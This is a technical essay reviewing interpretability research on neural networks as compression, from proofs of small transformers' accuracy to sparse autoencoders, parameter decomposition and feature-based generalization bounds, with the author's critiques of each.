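The last two rows differ by one piece of knowledge about the network. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y is 0, the first term is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. When y is 1, the first is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. The sum is never below 9, but minimizing the terms separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because each minimum uses a different y. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first term. The first term is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the lower bound rises to 9. This step doubles the certified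 accuracy and takes hardly any more computation.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters, which they take as evidence that shortening a proof requires understanding. The brute-force row has 2^30 free parameters, one for each combination of an input and a possible answer, but only 8,320 weights generate them all, so a weight file is the wrong baseline.

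### Assuming the worst about what nobody understands

When researchers test a circuit, they usually set the rest of the network to zero or to its average. A proof instead assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would lower the accuracy most. This rules out the lucky cancellations that can make a circuit look better than it is, but small errors can then add up until the bound is useless. Suppose 1,000 parts each contribute an error of 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10.

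The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices, and one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of the product. A proof that keeps only this pattern and bounds the rest still certifies 67.5%. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, short worst-case proofs may be impossible for large networks, and they suggest settling for arguments about typical errors.

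These proofs are a poor way to measure accuracy. Testing a typical network on 10,000 random sequences would guarantee, by Hoeffding's inequality, an accuracy of about 98.7% with 95% confidence, which is higher than the cubic proof guarantees. But a bound on the average error can't rule out a one-in-a-million failure. A proof establishes that the network is right on every sequence it counts, so none of those sequences can be a hidden trigger for a wrong answer. A trigger could still be among the sequences a proof leaves out, which are 5% of the total for the cubic proof and 30% for the sub-cubic one.

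The networks are also about as simple as a transformer can be. Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step. They say the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### A hidden layer as an integral

The max-of-four networks have no hidden layer of neurons. A hidden layer is harder to compress because its neurons apply a nonlinear function, without which any stack of matrices multiplies out to a single matrix. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shortened the explanation of a layer of 512 neurons that use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

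The networks add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. In 2023, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. worked out the inputs and outputs of the hidden layer in networks of this kind. But they established what the layer does by running it on every possible pair of numbers, which is the brute-force explanation.

The network represents a number a as a point on a circle at an angle ka, for a handful of values of k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, up to a reversal, so the hidden layer must double this angle to get k(a + b). Each neuron has a phase φ. It computes the ReLU of cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ), and its effect on the score of a possible answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase on the way out is almost exactly twice the phase on the way in, and that the phases are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the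 neurons therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve.

This account shortens the verification because the approximation error depends only on the rectangles' widths and the curve's steepness. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 half integrates to zero, so Yip and colleagues handle it separately. For the other half, the curve's slope never exceeds 1, so the error with n evenly spaced neurons is at most π²/n. If the roughly 116 neurons for one frequency in their main network were evenly spaced, the error would be at most 0.085, compared with an integral of up to 0.67. Their actual spacing is uneven, so the actual bound is looser.

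Calculating the bound takes work proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, so it doesn't require running every neuron on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds, meaning the possible error is smaller than the quantity the layer approximates. This is weaker than a guarantee on how often the whole network adds correctly, but it is good evidence for the interpretation, because a wrong account of the layer would be unlikely to give such a bound.

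### Scoring features by bits

All these proofs need an exact definition of the right answer, which nobody has for ordinary text. Another approach is to measure the description length of an explanation's parts and search for the shortest explanation.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, did this for sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries that rewrite a model's internal signals as sums of a few features. Alice wants to send Bob the signals in one layer. If Bob has the dictionary, she needs to send only the active features and their strengths. With L₀ active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

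L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

A published GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 features, 65 of them active on each token. Identifying the active features and sending their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the layer's 768 signals directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. This comparison favours the dictionary somewhat, because its reconstruction misses 7% of the variance. Alice must also send the dictionary itself, which takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, so using it saves bits overall only after roughly 39,000 tokens.

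Researchers usually train these dictionaries to make few features active at once. The extreme case is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text, so that each text activates only one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits per token for such a dictionary, with texts of 128 tokens. Their formula gives 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Both figures are above 1,405, so the sparsest description is not the shortest.

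The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, each appear in 10% of inputs. A dictionary with one feature for each has 0.2 active features on average and needs 0.94 bits per input to encode which are present. Adding a third feature for "A and B together", and using the other two only when a concept appears alone, lowers the average to 0.19 active features but raises the code length to 0.95 bits. If A and B nearly always appear together, the third feature shortens the code. Minimizing bits can therefore lead to either splitting or merging features, whereas maximizing sparsity always leads to splitting.

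On MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest contained features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest contained small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest code contained strokes that appear in several digits. A person might also describe a digit by its strokes, but the researchers only looked at the features and did not measure whether people understood them better.

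Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a short code interpretable only if people can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, and nobody could study them all if the meaning of one feature depended on the others.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A dictionary describes a network's signals but not the weights that compute them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed decomposing the weights instead. Their method writes the network's full list of weights as a sum of components, each as long as the original list. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, and removing that component should not affect how the network answers an arithmetic question.

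Braun and colleagues derive this goal from description length. If there are C components, and α is the number of bits for the strength of each simple piece, one input takes

Σ (α × rank + log₂ C) bits

where the sum runs over the active components. The rank counts the simple pieces in a component, and log₂ C bits say which component it is. With α = 8 and C = 1,024, two simple pieces that always act together take 36 bits as separate components but 26 as one, so the formula favours merging them.

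The formula counts the bits needed to say which components are active on an input, but not the bits needed to send the components themselves, so a decomposition can have a low score and an enormous total description length. Suppose we create a separate component for each of a million training inputs, with weights chosen so that it alone reproduces the network's output on that input. We then add one more component, which is never active, to make the components sum to the original weights. If each per-input component has rank 5, an input takes 5 × 8 + 20 = 60 bits, compared with 90 bits for a decomposition with 1,024 rank-1 components, five of them active at a time. The per-input decomposition scores lower even though it is only a lookup table of the training data and its components have nothing to do with how the network works.

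Braun and colleagues exclude lookup tables by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of inactive components is removed, fully or partially. A lookup table fails this test because leaving in the components for a few other inputs would change the output. Checking every combination is impossible, so the 2025 method estimated each component's importance from gradients. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, but it was sensitive to its settings. In a further test on a hand-built network, the published result was the best of many runs and still had visible errors.

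### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, breaks each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. A second network learns to predict how much each subcomponent matters at each position in the text.

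Training then tests those predictions by removing the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter, either at random or in the combination an optimizer finds most damaging. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are active very often, because an error in a subcomponent's weights does harm wherever the subcomponent is active. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that is active four times as often needs errors half as large to keep the total harm the same, which takes one more bit per weight.

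Of 38,912 possible subcomponents, the method used 9,972, and on average 205 of them mattered at any position. Listing those 205 takes about 2,700 bits, but the decomposition as a whole is not necessarily shorter than the weights. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the full set contains between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices it replaces. By its listed dimensions, the network that predicts which subcomponents matter has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model.

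The active subcomponents account for much, but not all, of the model's behaviour. The model's loss on new text is 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 with random removals. With only the important subcomponents left, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, about what it was after 8–12% of the model's training.

The model's predictions change much more when an optimizer is used to choose damaging removals from the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The table shows how large these changes are.

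| Optimizer steps | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures are in nats, as is usual, uniform guessing would give at most 10.8, so after 160 steps, removing parts that supposedly don't matter is far worse than guessing uniformly.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to survive every possible removal of mechanisms. A network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons by letting them overlap, but each inactive mechanism then adds a little noise, which normally cancels. An optimizer could remove the mechanisms with negative noise and keep those with positive noise. The same gap between typical and worst-case errors makes short proofs hard to find. To limit this effect, the optimizer had to apply the same removals across a batch of 128 texts. The results in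 the table already include that restriction, so noise in individual inputs seems unlikely to explain them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible but have no satisfying answer to how much is enough.

They did use the decomposition to change the model, editing one subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model was more likely to complete them with the letter "o". They chose this edit because it looked easy, and LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The edit is still better evidence of understanding than a low bit count, because they worked it out from what the subcomponent appeared to do.

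Bushnaq and colleagues minimize the description length of the weights that matter on an input. Their most important caveat is that this is only a proxy for the description length of the computation those weights perform. Two hundred rank-one pieces can interact in complicated ways through the model's nonlinear steps, and the formula leaves out those interactions. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. They say the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

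### Adding the cost of interpretation

A description can be short and still use concepts that its reader doesn't have. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a term for this. Their compositional description length is

representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe each part of a network and how the parts connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. Their sum is an upper limit on the length of the explanation. Restructuring a network into simpler parts therefore helps only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. If a new set of parts saves 500 bits of description but takes 800 more bits to relate to familiar concepts, the explanation has become longer. The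 Sheffer stroke is an example, since it reduces logic to one connective that few people can read.

The proposal identifies the right problem, which is measuring the interpretation cost, but doesn't solve it. Nobody knows how to measure this cost, and it varies from reader to reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives the shortest codewords to the structures that people find easiest to interpret, such as sparse ones. Any compression under that code would improve the explanation, but designing the code requires knowing how to measure the interpretation cost. They also appeal to a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model. Their formal results don't depend on this conjecture, and the paper contains no experiments.

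The argument that the connections stay manageable relies on a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a reasonable number of small steps. The AES cipher is efficiently computable too, so such a breakdown can't be enough to make a function understandable.

Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to reconstruct each part of the network accurately, not only its final output. If every part is reconstructed exactly, the whole must also be correct. They also allow a small error in each part, which is risky because, as the max-of-four proofs show, tiny errors in each matrix can leave no useful guarantee about the product.

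### A generalization bound from active features

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) try to connect explanations directly to generalization. They propose that the number of features a language model uses, rather than the number of its weights, limits the gap between its loss on a sample and its loss on new text.

They start with a finished model and a finished sparse autoencoder with m features, and replace the signals in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They then restrict the autoencoder to a pool of P features. There are C(m, P) possible pools, so the Occam bound applies with ln C(m, P) in place of the code length. The bound on the original model's loss adds four main terms:

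- the loss of the restricted model on N sample texts
- the difference in loss between the original model and the one with the reconstruction
- a penalty for inputs that use features outside the pool
- a complexity term, B√[(P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N], where B is the largest possible loss

The bound requires that the texts be independent and that neither the model nor the autoencoder depend on them. The loss must also have an upper limit, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensure by mixing in a uniform guess, and the pool of features must cover nearly all inputs. With 70,000 texts of 32 tokens each, the bound for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. When they chose the pool from only 1,000 texts, a third of the inputs used features outside it and the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous.

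The pool for the successful GPT-2 bound contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features. Few features are active on any one token, but over many texts the model uses nearly all of them. It is therefore hard to see the bound as evidence that the model needs only a small vocabulary of concepts.

The complexity term is also much larger than it needs to be. It uses P ln(em/P), an upper limit on ln C(m, P) that is loose when the pool contains almost all the features. Here the limit is about 24,600, while the exact value is about 1,050, because listing the 177 features left out is enough to specify the pool. Using the exact value would lower the bound to about 9.3 bits. If the pool contained all the features, there would be nothing to choose and the term would almost vanish. The term thus measures how much freedom there was in choosing the pool and is a poor measure of the model's complexity.

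Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would give a tighter bound. By their figures, it would guarantee a loss of at most about 7.7 bits. They prefer their own bound because it separates the loss into interpretable terms. But their bound requires texts that are new to the model, so it is a held-out test with extra terms. It doesn't explain why training on other texts produced a model that does well on these.

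### Weight codes and explanations side by side

The table compares the main weight codes with these ways of measuring explanations. Only some of them have guarantees, and the guarantees cover different things.

| Measure | What it describes | Who decodes it | Error allowed | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless weight code | The exact weights | A computer with the decoder | None | That the receiver has the same network |
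| Pruned or rounded weights | A compressed network | A computer with the decoder | Any difference from the original network | With a code fixed in advance, a probable limit on the compressed network's average error |
| Requential code | A student network | A computer that repeats the training | Any difference between student and teacher | A probable limit on the student's average loss |
| Max-of-four proof (Gross and colleagues) | The network's answers to all inputs | Anyone who repeats the calculation | Unexplained parts take their worst values | A minimum accuracy, with certainty |
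| Modular-addition proof (Yip and colleagues) | The output of one hidden layer | Anyone who repeats the calculation | The gap between the neurons' sum and the integral | A limit on that gap for all inputs |
| Autoencoder code (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | The signals in one layer | A person who knows what the features mean | A chosen reconstruction error | Nothing by itself |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | The weights that matter on each input | A person who has studied the subcomponents | Changes in output after removals | Nothing beyond the removals tested |
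| Compositional description length (Gauderis and colleagues) | The parts, their connections and their meanings | A person with particular concepts | A chosen error in each part | An upper limit on the explanation's length, if someone can measure both costs |
| Active-feature bound (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | The pool of features a model uses | A computer with the model and autoencoder | Reconstruction error and features outside the pool | A probable limit on the finished model's average loss |
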